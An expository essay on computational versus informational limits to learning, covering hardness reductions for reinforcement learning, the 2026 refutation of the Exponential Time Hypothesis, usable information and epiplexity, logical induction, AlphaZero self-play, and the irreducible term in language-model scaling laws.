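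Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1985 that a fast randomised algorithm for such formulas would give one for every problem in NP. NP would then equal RP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with errors in only one direction. So unless NP = RP, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves the learning task. For two actions, the proof splits each three-way choice into two two-way choices.

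With unlimited computation, an agent could solve this environment with little experience. At each step, the three available flips reveal an unsatisfied clause. The agent picks a target assignment that satisfies every clause it has seen so far and moves towards it. If it has already seen the next unsatisfied clause, one of the flips brings it closer to the target. If the clause is new, it picks a new target. With 100 variables and 430 clauses, it needs at most 431 targets and 100 steps for each, or about 43,000 steps. But each time it picks a target, it has to solve a 3-SAT problem.

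### What noise and structure change

The difficulty depends on the rewards being random. If the agent's reward were the probability in the formula, instead of a 1 with that probability, the agent could learn from a single failed search exactly how many variables were still wrong. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that when rewards have no noise, an existing algorithm solves the whole linear task in time proportional to *d* × H.

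An exact reward can contain far more information than a noisy one. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) describes sets of reward functions for which one exact reward is enough to identify the best action, but which become impossible to learn when the rewards have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise creates an informational limit for these sets, but a computational limit in the linear task, where samples are still sufficient.

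Computation can also be the obstacle when rewards are noiseless. Brukhim and colleagues construct a set of reward functions for which two exact queries are always enough to find the best action, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it unless RP = NP. A fast algorithm can still find a function in the set that fits the rewards seen so far, so the difficulty lies in using the data to find the best action.

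The 2022 proof also gives a stronger bound, under a stronger assumption about how long 3-SAT takes. It rules out algorithms that run in about *d*^(log *d* / log log *d*) time, which is quasi-polynomial. After roughly that many episodes, failed searches would start to produce useful rewards, so Kane and colleagues redesigned the game in 2023 to make such rewards exponentially rare. They divide play into rounds and force the agent to flip variables in each one, which steadily lowers the reward available to an agent that hasn't found the solution. Under the same assumption about 3-SAT, this rules out algorithms that run in about exp(*d*^(1/4)) time when the episode length *H* is at least *d*, the number of features. The best algorithms they give take about exp(*d*) or exp(√*H*) time, whichever is less.

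Efficient algorithms exist when the value of every policy is linear in the features and the agent can query any state it likes. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, study the case where only a limited set of policies has linear values. If the set consists of greedy policies, which always take the action with the highest score, finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard. For softmax policies, which choose randomly but favour high scores, they rule out running times exponential in about *d*^(1/3), again under the stronger assumption about 3-SAT.

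Researchers have also closed some gaps that once looked similar. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) lists several efficient algorithms for a related linear setting, including one for environments with predictable transitions and another for a fixed number of actions. Earlier methods needed few samples but had to solve intractable optimisation problems. Their slowness came from the methods themselves, so a slow best-known algorithm is much weaker evidence of a computational limit than a reduction is.

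### When exploring is harder than predicting

Modern systems often predict well on tasks that are theoretically intractable in general. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) shows that, given an assumption from cryptography, reinforcement learning can require a lot of computation even when prediction requires little.

They study environments with a few hidden states and a huge number of possible observations. For example, a robot might be in one of ten rooms and see a different camera image each time. Every image determines the room, but the agent doesn't know the function that maps images to rooms. In the prediction task, the learner receives images with noisy labels that depend only on the room, and it predicts the labels of new images. In the exploration task, the agent has no labels and must learn to reach every reachable room. Both tasks need only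 a modest number of samples.

The assumption concerns learning parities with noise. The task is to find a secret string of *n* bits. Each sample lists some randomly chosen positions in the string and labels the number of 1s at those positions odd or even, but the label is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ. Without errors, linear algebra recovers the string from a little more than *n* samples. With *n* = 100 and δ = 0.01, each label is wrong 49% of the time. An agent with unlimited computation could still find the string from about a million samples by checking all 2^100 possibilities. Golowich and colleagues assume that the time any practical algorithm needs grows faster than any fixed power of 1/δ as the error rate approaches one half.

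A simplified version of their construction has two hidden states, 0 and 1. Each observation contains a noisy parity sample with the hidden state added to the answer, so a 1 switches the answer between odd and even. The observation also contains an encrypted copy of the state. This copy ensures that the observation determines the state, but it is useless without the secret.

A predictor, which has labels, can subtract the label from the answer. This cancels the hidden state and leaves an ordinary parity sample, with slightly more noise because the label is noisy too. An explorer has no labels, but it sees two consecutive observations and knows how its action changed the state. It can cancel the state by combining the two answers, but this also combines their heavy noise. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the labels are right 60% of the time. The predictor's samples are then wrong 49.8% of the time, and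 the explorer's 49.98%. Both could find the secret with enough samples, but under the assumption, the explorer's computation grows much faster as δ shrinks.

The full proof uses longer episodes, in which random actions would explore badly. For any chosen power, it gives a set of environments where exploration takes longer than prediction by at least that power of the problem's size. A second theorem covers agents that seek reward. Assuming that sufficiently secure encryption exists, these agents have no efficient method in some environments, even if they can use a prediction routine with small, but not exponentially small, error without counting its computation time.

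The gap disappears in some simpler settings. Golowich and colleagues show that a good prediction routine is enough when episodes last one step, when transitions are predictable, or when the data already cover all the hidden states.

*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) shows that, under a mild condition, efficient exploration in the general case requires a routine for predicting labels that depend on a pair of observations, and that such a routine is sufficient. One such label is whether one room can follow another. If the agent can return to any observation it has already seen and try a different action, it only needs to predict labels from single observations. Being able to reset the environment, as in a simulator, can therefore save computation as well as samples.

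### Proved limits and conditional ones

Informational limits like the one at Lock A are proved outright within a model. If the model is wrong, for example because the lock's owner tends to choose birthdays, the bound no longer applies.

Some computational limits are equally firm. Turing proved that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and Putnam argued that no computable predictor is universal. However, the limits in the learning tasks above are conditional. Each task has no fast algorithm if some other problem has none, and nobody has proved that any of those other problems lacks one. Proving it for 3-SAT would show that P does not equal NP.

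The assumptions also differ in strength. NP ≠ RP means only that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one. The stronger bounds need an assumption about how far beyond polynomial time 3-SAT goes. Other assumptions concern random inputs rather than worst-case ones. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes lower bounds in statistics that rest on the assumed difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network. With a million points, exhaustive search could identify a hidden group of about 50, because a random network of that size almost never contains such a large group by chance. Researchers conjecture that no fast algorithm can find groups much smaller than the square root of the number of points, which is 1,000 in this example.

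### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with *n* variables in 2^(*cn*) steps. Hundreds of results in computer science depend on it, and the strongest bounds for linear reinforcement learning depend on a version that also covers randomised algorithms.

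The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier without human input. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

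2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so for any *c* it eventually falls below *cn*. The algorithms are deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm counts as a randomised one that ignores its random bits, so they also refute the randomised version.

| Task | Running time excluded | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planning in a known POMDP | Polynomial | P ≠ PSPACE | Open |
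| Linear values, noisy rewards (Kane) | Polynomial | NP ≠ RP | Open |
| The same task (Kane) | About *d*^(log *d* / log log *d*) | Randomised ETH | False |
| The same task, long episodes (Kane and colleagues) | About exp(*d*^(1/4)) | Randomised ETH | False |
| Linear values for greedy policies (Karimi and Tan) | Polynomial | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Linear values for softmax policies (Karimi and Tan) | About exp(*d*^(1/3)) | Randomised ETH | False |
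| Bandits that need two queries (Brukhim and colleagues) | Polynomial | NP ≠ RP | Open |
| Exploration compared with prediction (Golowich and colleagues) | Prediction time multiplied by any chosen power of the problem's size, for suitable environments | Noisy parities are hard | Open |

The 2023 theorem still holds as a conditional statement that linear reinforcement learning takes exponential time if the randomised ETH is true. Without that assumption, it implies nothing about how long the task takes. The new algorithms do not directly speed up learning either, because the reductions turn formulas into learning tasks and so can only convert fast learning algorithms into fast 3-SAT algorithms.

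Planning is also affected. Dobson and colleagues cite a 2022 lower bound to show that approximate planning in their setting can't run in polynomial time. That bound assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), so a polynomial-time algorithm may again be possible.

### What a weaker hypothesis would restore

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, nine years before ETH. They prove that it is equivalent to Weak ETH, which other researchers recently proposed and which says that for every ε greater than 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms' running times don't contradict either hypothesis, because they divide the *n* in the exponent by roughly the square root of its logarithm, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*.

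Many results based on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form under weak ETH. Suppose a reduction turns a formula with *s* variables and clauses into a task of size L = *s*^*b*. ETH would have ruled out running times well below 2^(L^(1/*b*)), while weak ETH rules out running times of 2^(L^(1/*b* − ε)) for every ε greater than 0. Brunner and colleagues prove this for randomised algorithms too, under a randomised version of the hypothesis.

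Brunner and colleagues don't discuss reinforcement learning, so what follows is an inference. In the 2023 reduction, the number of features grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of variables. The same calculation would then rule out running times of about exp(*d*^(1/4 − ε)), slightly less than before, and the bound for softmax policies would hold again, with an exponent of 1/3 − ε. Someone would have to check the details, because these reductions let a learning algorithm interact with a simulator, whereas their framework converts a formula into a single input.

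The quasi-polynomial bound of 2022 appears to need an even weaker assumption. Its proof leaves *r* free, so the number of features, *d*, can be made far larger than the number of variables, *v*. If *r* is a suitable power of *v*, then log *d* is also roughly a power of *v*. The bound then still holds, up to a constant in the exponent, if solving formulas with at most one solution takes at least 2^(*v*^*c*) steps for some fixed *c* greater than 0. The randomised version of Weak ETH implies this. Converting ordinary formulas to ones with at most one solution can square the number of variables, but that only halves *c*. This weaker requirement is also an inference from the proof, not a published theorem.

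Weak ETH is unproven, as ETH was. Brunner and colleagues already list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if it fails, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers many of the old bounds for graph problems from a different assumption, about how hard it is to find groups of fully connected points. Many treated 27 years of failed attempts to refute ETH as good evidence for it, and the same kind of evidence supports its replacements.

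### What the theorems say about actual cost

The refutation makes no practical difference to how much computation 3-SAT takes, because the savings appear only for inputs too large to ever exist. Ignoring constants, the new exponent is about 0.66*n* when *n* is 2^100 and still about 0.13*n* when *n* is 2^10,000.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that one version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The version in the main text is an exhaustive search below 2^(10^10) variables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved form of Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier methods only above about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. He also proves that, counting only the main term of the running time, no algorithm of the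 same general type can gain anything on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

Hardness results have the same weakness. If an algorithm solved the linear learning task in time proportional to *d*, the 2022 reduction would turn it into a 3-SAT algorithm that takes about *v*^24 steps. Exhaustive search takes 2^*v* steps, which is fewer until *v* reaches about 180, when the learning task has about 2 × 10^18 features. So the theorem is compatible with a fast algorithm for every task of realistic size.

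"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size *n* of the input. An exponential algorithm that takes 1.001^*n* steps needs only about 22,000 for *n* = 10,000, while a polynomial algorithm that takes *n*^20 steps needs 10^60 for *n* = 1,000. To claim that an agent can't complete a particular calculation, one needs an estimate of the number of steps for that size of input.

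### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness describes the worst case. Assuming P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but one might still solve nearly all the instances that arise in practice. The environments in the 2022 proof are hard only if the formulas used to build them are hard, and nobody has suggested that robotics tasks or games resemble these environments.

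Golowich and colleagues point out that in supervised learning, theorists believe neural networks are intractable to learn in general, yet people routinely train them successfully, presumably because natural data have some helpful structure that nobody has described precisely. The researchers therefore compare the difficulty of exploration with that of prediction, instead of asking whether exploration is hard in absolute terms. If real data make prediction easy, a proof that exploration is hard only because prediction is hard is weak evidence that exploration is hard in practice.

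The paper assumes that noisy parity problems are hard for nearly every randomly chosen secret. Cryptographers need this property because a cipher that is hard to break only for a few unusual keys is useless. Hard environments should therefore be typical of the paper's family, but the family is artificial, with encrypted states and a noise rate set just below one half.

The noisy parity assumption is separate from ETH and from the assumptions behind lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Lattice ciphers rely on a related problem, learning with errors, which uses arithmetic on larger numbers instead of single bits. Attacks on lattices typically search for short vectors, a method that has no direct equivalent when every entry is 0 or 1. No known reduction turns a fast algorithm for structured lattices into one for noisy parities, so progress against lattice ciphers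 would not by itself undermine the separation between exploration and prediction.

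## Can computation alone produce knowledge?

An agent that works out what its data imply seems to learn something, although it has observed nothing new. A recent example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's Claude model and released it on November 20, 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein reports that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A program that listed every valid proof from those axioms, shortest first, would eventually have printed a proof of the hypothesis.

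In Shannon's information theory, however, a statement that could not have been false carries no information, and processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source. By that measure, mathematicians learned nothing in November, and no one learns anything by decrypting a message or by training a chess program on only the rules.

### Why processing adds nothing in Shannon's theory

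The entropy H(W) of an unknown quantity W is the average log loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The mutual information I(X; W) is the number of bits by which seeing the data X reduces that loss. If someone computes Y from X alone, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Anyone who has X can compute Y from it and then make whatever prediction Y allows, so the best prediction from X is at least as good as the best prediction from Y. But "best" means the best prediction by any mathematical function, however long it takes to compute. An observer who can use any such function already knows every consequence of what it has seen, so giving it Y would not improve its predictions.

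In the 128-switch version of Lock B, for example, the scrambled display and a slip of paper with the code written on it each carry 128 bits of information about the code, but only the paper helps someone who can't unscramble the display.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kolmogorov complexity has the same property. A program that prints x can be combined with a program for the function f to print f(x), so K(f(x)) exceeds K(x) by at most about the length of the program for f, however long the computation takes.

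### Information that a limited observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the best of all functions with the best of those that a particular observer can use. They call this set of predictors V and define:

- H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average log loss on Y that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X
- I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without X

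I_V is the usable information, in bits, that X gives this observer about Y. If V contains every function, it equals Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose a general's intercepted letters order an attack or a retreat equally often, in wording nobody could guess. The general encrypts them with RSA, a cipher with a public encryption key and a secret decryption key. Without reading a letter, the best prediction gives each order a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. Let V be a set of programs that can interpret ordinary text but can't decrypt. They can't improve on that prediction by reading the encrypted letters, so the usable information is zero. Once the letters are decrypted, the best program in V might be right 90% of the time and give each of its answers a probability of 90%. Its loss falls to about 0.47 bits, so the plain text carries about 0.53 bits of usable information. Shannon's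 measure gives 1 bit in both cases, provided the full text leaves no doubt about the order.

Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can "create usable information". *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same kind of gain as making existing information more usable, without creating any. These are two descriptions of the same numbers, and neither contradicts Shannon's theorem, which concerns unrestricted predictors. The theorem's inequality also holds for a limited observer if V includes every predictor that first processes X in the given way and then applies some member of V. It can fail only when the observer couldn't have done the processing itself.

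Choosing V is a more serious difficulty. Finzi and colleagues object that limiting a predictor's running time doesn't limit the time needed to find that predictor. A program with the general's secret key built in decrypts letters quickly. If V contains every fast program, it contains this one, so the encrypted letters count as fully usable even though only the general has the key.

### A few hundred bits or a million

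A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. JAX, a software library for machine learning, generates its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

A publicly known generator that expands a secret seed of 256 random bits into a million bits has at most 2^256 possible outputs, so the entropy of its output is at most 256 bits. An observer with unlimited computation can run the generator on every seed and discard those that don't match the bits seen so far. Each new bit eliminates about half of the remaining wrong seeds. After 300 bits, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is less than one in ten trillion, and the observer can predict the other 999,700 bits. Solomonoff's predictor wouldn't need to know the generator. If the generator's program is 4,000 bits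 long, the predictor makes at most about 4,300 mistakes in total.

A limited observer can't try all 2^256 seeds, which is about 10^77. If the generator is secure, the observer can't predict any bit noticeably better than chance, and it loses about a million bits over the sequence. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this for any predictor that runs in polynomial time, under the hardness assumption that secure generators exist. So a deterministic program can turn 256 bits of unpredictability into nearly a million for a limited observer, which the data-processing inequality rules out for an unlimited one.

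Suppose someone tells the limited observer the seed. It can then run the generator and predict everything that follows. Those 256 bits of information replace a computation that the limited observer could not have completed. The unlimited observer learns nothing from being told, because it has already worked out the seed.

### Separating structure from noise

Both observers' losses measure how unpredictable the sequence is to them. Finzi and colleagues also want to measure how much there is to learn. Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimises

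length of P + average log loss of P on X.

The program's length is the data's epiplexity, and its log loss is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that an observer with that much time can find, and the entropy is what still looks random to that observer.

For the million-bit sequence, a limited observer's best program gives every bit even odds. This program might be 50 bits long with a loss of a million bits, so the sequence has almost no structure and a great deal of noise for this observer. The best program for an observer with unlimited time contains the generator and averages over all the seeds. It is about 4,000 bits long and has a loss of 256 bits. The sequence contains more structure for this observer because the observer has time to use the generator's description.

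Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and measuring how much information each one learns, which is roughly the area between its loss curve and its final loss. One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of 0s and 1s where a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained networks to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. The networks quickly learned a rule with simple, periodic behaviour (rule 15) and made no progress on a chaotic one (rule 30). On rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, the loss kept falling slowly during training, so only this rule had high epiplexity.

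This is good evidence about what those networks could learn, but weaker evidence about computation in general. Applying rule 30 to 64 cells for 48 steps takes 3,072 cell updates, which any computer can do almost instantly. The final row looks like noise only to a predictor that hasn't learned the rule or can't compute the intermediate steps.

In a further experiment, some networks could write out the intermediate rows of rule 54. With little computation, these did worse than networks that predicted the final row directly. The direct networks' epiplexity rose at first, probably because they were learning how more and more of the moving patterns behave. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the rule itself, which is much shorter than a list of its effects. A limited observer may therefore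 need concepts that an unlimited one could do without by just running the rule.

The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Shannon's measure assigns the same total information to both orders, but working out the final position from the moves is easy, while inferring the moves from the position is hard. The harder order gave higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on other tasks, both networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one trained on the harder order was clearly better at judging which player was ahead and by how much.

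High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any given task, and the estimates are rough. The simpler method typically gives values several times higher than the more rigorous one. As for how large epiplexity can be, it has only been proved so far that, if one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their size. The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30, whereas trained networks appear to absorb megabytes of information.

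### Betting on facts that logic already determines

A limited agent also needs to decide how confident to be in a statement it can't yet prove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we haven't seen. We may be unsure of the output because the input was a coin toss we didn't see, or because we know the input but haven't had time to work out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking can settle the question about π but not the one about the coin. Uncertainty that thinking alone could remove is called logical uncertainty.

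Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies "the digit is a 7", as it implies every mathematical truth, so a perfectly consistent Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. To be consistent in this sense, an agent must know all the consequences of its beliefs, which is also the assumption behind the data-processing inequality.

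Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices. A slow process publishes theorems one after another. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day exploits the market, because it can lose only what it spends before the proof appears and then gains 50 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices can't be exploited by any trader whose strategy comes from a polynomial-time program.

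"Logical Induction" proves that a program can meet this standard. Each day, the program combines the orders of a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, and looks for prices at which the combination can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must not jump suddenly as prices change.

Several guarantees follow:

- The price of every sentence converges. Provable sentences tend to $1 and refutable ones to $0, and in the limit all prices obey the laws of probability.
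- The reasoner can learn patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The reasoner becomes nearly certain that the output on input *n* will be one of those three by day *n*, even if running the program would take until long after that.
- If a series of statements looks random to every fast strategy that can see the prices, the reasoner learns the right frequency. It gives "this digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10% when the digit is too far out to compute.

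All of these hold only eventually, with no useful bound on when. No program can calculate how long the price of each provable sentence takes to come within any given margin of $1, because it could then determine which sentences are provable, and no program can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal" and say the algorithm is not for practical use. It also doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about. Their first example of a conjecture supported by "quite a bit of evidence" was the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody in 2016 could have used the theory to work out how confident to be in it.

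### What AlphaZero gained from self-play

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network estimates how good each move is and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to explore promising lines of play, and the resulting games provide training data for the network. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from random play with no knowledge except the rules and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

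Since the rules of chess already determine the best play, a player with unlimited computation would gain nothing from practice. For a player with limited computation, self-play is a form of computation, and it takes a lot of it. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that self-play in chess took about 20 million games over four hours to reach superhuman play, and about 44 million over nine hours to beat Stockfish, then the best chess program. The first figure works out to about 1,400 games a second.

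Finzi and colleagues ask where the megabytes in such a network come from, since the rules and the learning algorithm are both short. The rules, the algorithm and the random seed are enough to reproduce the network, so its Kolmogorov complexity is small. Random choices during self-play add some Shannon information to the network, but none of it is about chess, because those choices don't affect the rules. The network is best understood as a store of computed results. Someone who receives a copy doesn't have to compute millions of games, even though everything the network gets right about chess already followed from the rules.

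These results are also specialised. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same method learned all three games, but a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. No amount of self-play could reveal that a particular opponent tends to blunder in endgames, because the rules don't determine that. The agent would need to observe the opponent or have a record of their games.

### Does the distinction survive for a limited agent?

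Suppose an agent receives two files of a million bits each, one from coin flips and the other from a secure generator with a secret seed. The agent can't tell them apart with any test it has time to run, so it should give even odds on every bit of both. The files also work about equally well in ordinary uses. For example, a sorting program that uses a file to make its random choices must run about equally fast with either one, since otherwise the agent could tell them apart by timing the program.

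One could conclude that such an agent has only one kind of ignorance. It assigns the same probabilities to a distant digit of π as to the roll of a ten-sided die. Reading that digit in a table or being told a seed is an observation like any other. On this view, usable information is the quantity that matters, and no real observer has the unlimited computation that Shannon's measure assumes.

That argument works for bets made now, but not for deciding what to do about the ignorance. As with Locks A and B, a better algorithm could help with the generator's file but not with the coin flips. Someone who stores an encrypted message today may be able to read it in ten years without intercepting anything else. Even with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked in Lean, mathematicians who want to understand it need more thought and computation, not more data. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,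 checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that the checks verify the proof without explaining it, and in late November Rubinstein's 265-page guide still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

A limited agent often knows whether it lacks information or computation, because it knows where the question came from. For example, it can't calculate the 10^100th digit of π, but it knows that observing the world wouldn't help. With a file of unknown origin, it may not be able to tell which it lacks. Finding a seed that reproduced the file would prove that its ignorance was computational, but no similar discovery could prove that the file has no short description. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that any given formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which it can't prove a lower bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of any particular string. However long the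 agent searches without success, a short program that prints the file might still exist.

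## How can one tell which limit a real system has hit?

Because no real system can have unlimited computation, researchers change one resource at a time by a finite amount and see whether the errors shrink. They can increase computation while holding the data fixed, or add data while holding computation fixed. They can also compare the system with a known optimum, or do one step of its work for it.

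### Finite versions of the test

If extra computation on the same data reduces the error, at least part of the error was computational. If it doesn't, the error may still be computational, because the extra computation may have been too little or badly used. For example, a computer a million times faster would still fail at Lock B with 128 switches, even though the display determines the code.

The effect of adding data is harder to interpret. If new data helps, the system may have lacked information, or the data may only have saved it a computation. Telling a limited observer the seed of a pseudorandom generator does the latter, as does showing a worked solution to a student who can't solve an equation. If a lot of relevant new data doesn't help, the system is more likely to be limited by computation, its prior or real randomness.

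On tasks small enough to solve exactly, one can separate the error caused by limited data from the error caused by the agent. Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 flips, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The best available probability of another head is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 2/3. If the coin is in fact fair and a network gives heads a probability of 90%, the network is off by 40 percentage points. About 17 of those points come from having seen only ten flips, and unlimited computation would not remove them. The other 23 or so come from the network's calculation or prior. The transformers that matched the exact Bayesian answer on random context trees passed a test of this kind, though success on small tasks doesn't guarantee success on large ones.

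The last procedure is to give the system an oracle, a source of correct answers for one step. If the failure goes away, that step was the obstacle. The oracle must supply only what the system could have worked out from its own history, as a calculator does. An answer key containing facts the system never observed adds information as well as computation.

### What the constant in a scaling law contains

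For large language models, researchers usually vary size and data together and fit a formula to the results. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* is the source of the standard one, known as the Chinchilla law after the model *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the measured losses of many models.

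*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the formula to models with 14 to 600 million parameters. For 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, the fitted constants give a loss of about 1.35 + 0.67 + 0.68, or 2.7 nats per token. Doubling the parameters would reduce this by 0.12, and doubling the data by 0.18.

One possible reading is that the second term reflects a lack of computation, the third a lack of information and E the randomness of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) takes the standard view that E is the loss of the best possible predictor, which no increase in N or D can reduce. Some such minimum must exist because people can continue a sentence in more than one way. As *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) points out, even an omniscient predictor can have a log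 loss above zero.

But a fitted E need not equal that minimum. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), researchers trained networks to compress and reconstruct the internal signals of a language model. They expected E to be zero because a large enough network could reconstruct the signals perfectly, but the formula fitted much worse with E set to zero. They suspect that parts of the signals have so little structure that networks improve on them extremely slowly as they grow. On pure noise, the loss fell only as N^(−0.04), so a network ten times larger would lower it by about 9%. Over the range of sizes that is practical to test, such a flat curve is easy to mistake for a constant.

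The estimate of E also depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla law gives a substantial E, while Farseer gives one close to zero. Even with one formula, the uncertainty is large. Qin and colleagues' 95% interval for E runs from 1.0 to 1.6.

The Chinchilla law also assumes that having less data adds the same amount of loss at every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with 100 million to 400 million tokens of text and found that this added loss grew with model size. A formula in which size and data interact fitted their results much better.

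The amount of context also affects the minimum loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from published models to an E of 0.593 bits per byte with 512 bytes of context. The best model measured in that setting had a loss of 0.638, so by this estimate only about 7% of its loss was avoidable. The minimum could be lower with more context. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports that models learn to use longer contexts as their training data grow.

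Pseudorandom data are the extreme case. If researchers fitted the formula to models trained on the output of a secure generator, the fit would assign nearly all the loss to E, even though a short program and a seed determine every bit. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that nobody can tell from a model's loss alone how much of it is inherent in the text, and that an estimate requires human judgement. But people are limited observers too, and may mistake structure for randomness. It is safest to read E as the loss that one family of models, trained in one way, would approach if the trend continued.

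### Training on the same text with more computation

The third term has a similar problem, because it depends on how much a training method gets out of each token. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 1,500 books, with no limit on computation.

With the usual settings, extra computation soon stopped helping. More passes through the text or more parameters eventually made predictions of new text worse, because the models were fitting chance patterns in the training text. The lowest loss was 3.75. Someone who stopped there might have concluded that no more could be learned from the data.

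Kim and colleagues then strengthened weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount. The loss now fell steadily with size, following

0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N in billions of parameters. By this curve, a single model of unlimited size would reach 3.43. That looked like another limit, but three models of 300 million parameters each, with their predictions combined, got below it. The researchers think that each model in such an ensemble happens to learn different features of the text. By extrapolating to an unlimited number of unlimited-size models, they estimate that the loss could fall to 3.17.

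Reaching 3.17 with the usual settings would require 5.17 times as much text, a figure that relies on extrapolation. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched what the usual settings would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

We can use these numbers to roughly break down the original loss of 3.75. Fits across larger amounts of text suggest that with unlimited text and computation, the loss would fall to between 1.89 and 1.96. If we take 1.92 as the loss that would remain, another 0.58 is computational, since more computation on the same tokens would remove it. The other 1.25 comes partly from information that the 200 million tokens don't contain and partly from structure that a better method could still find in them, but the experiment can't separate the two.

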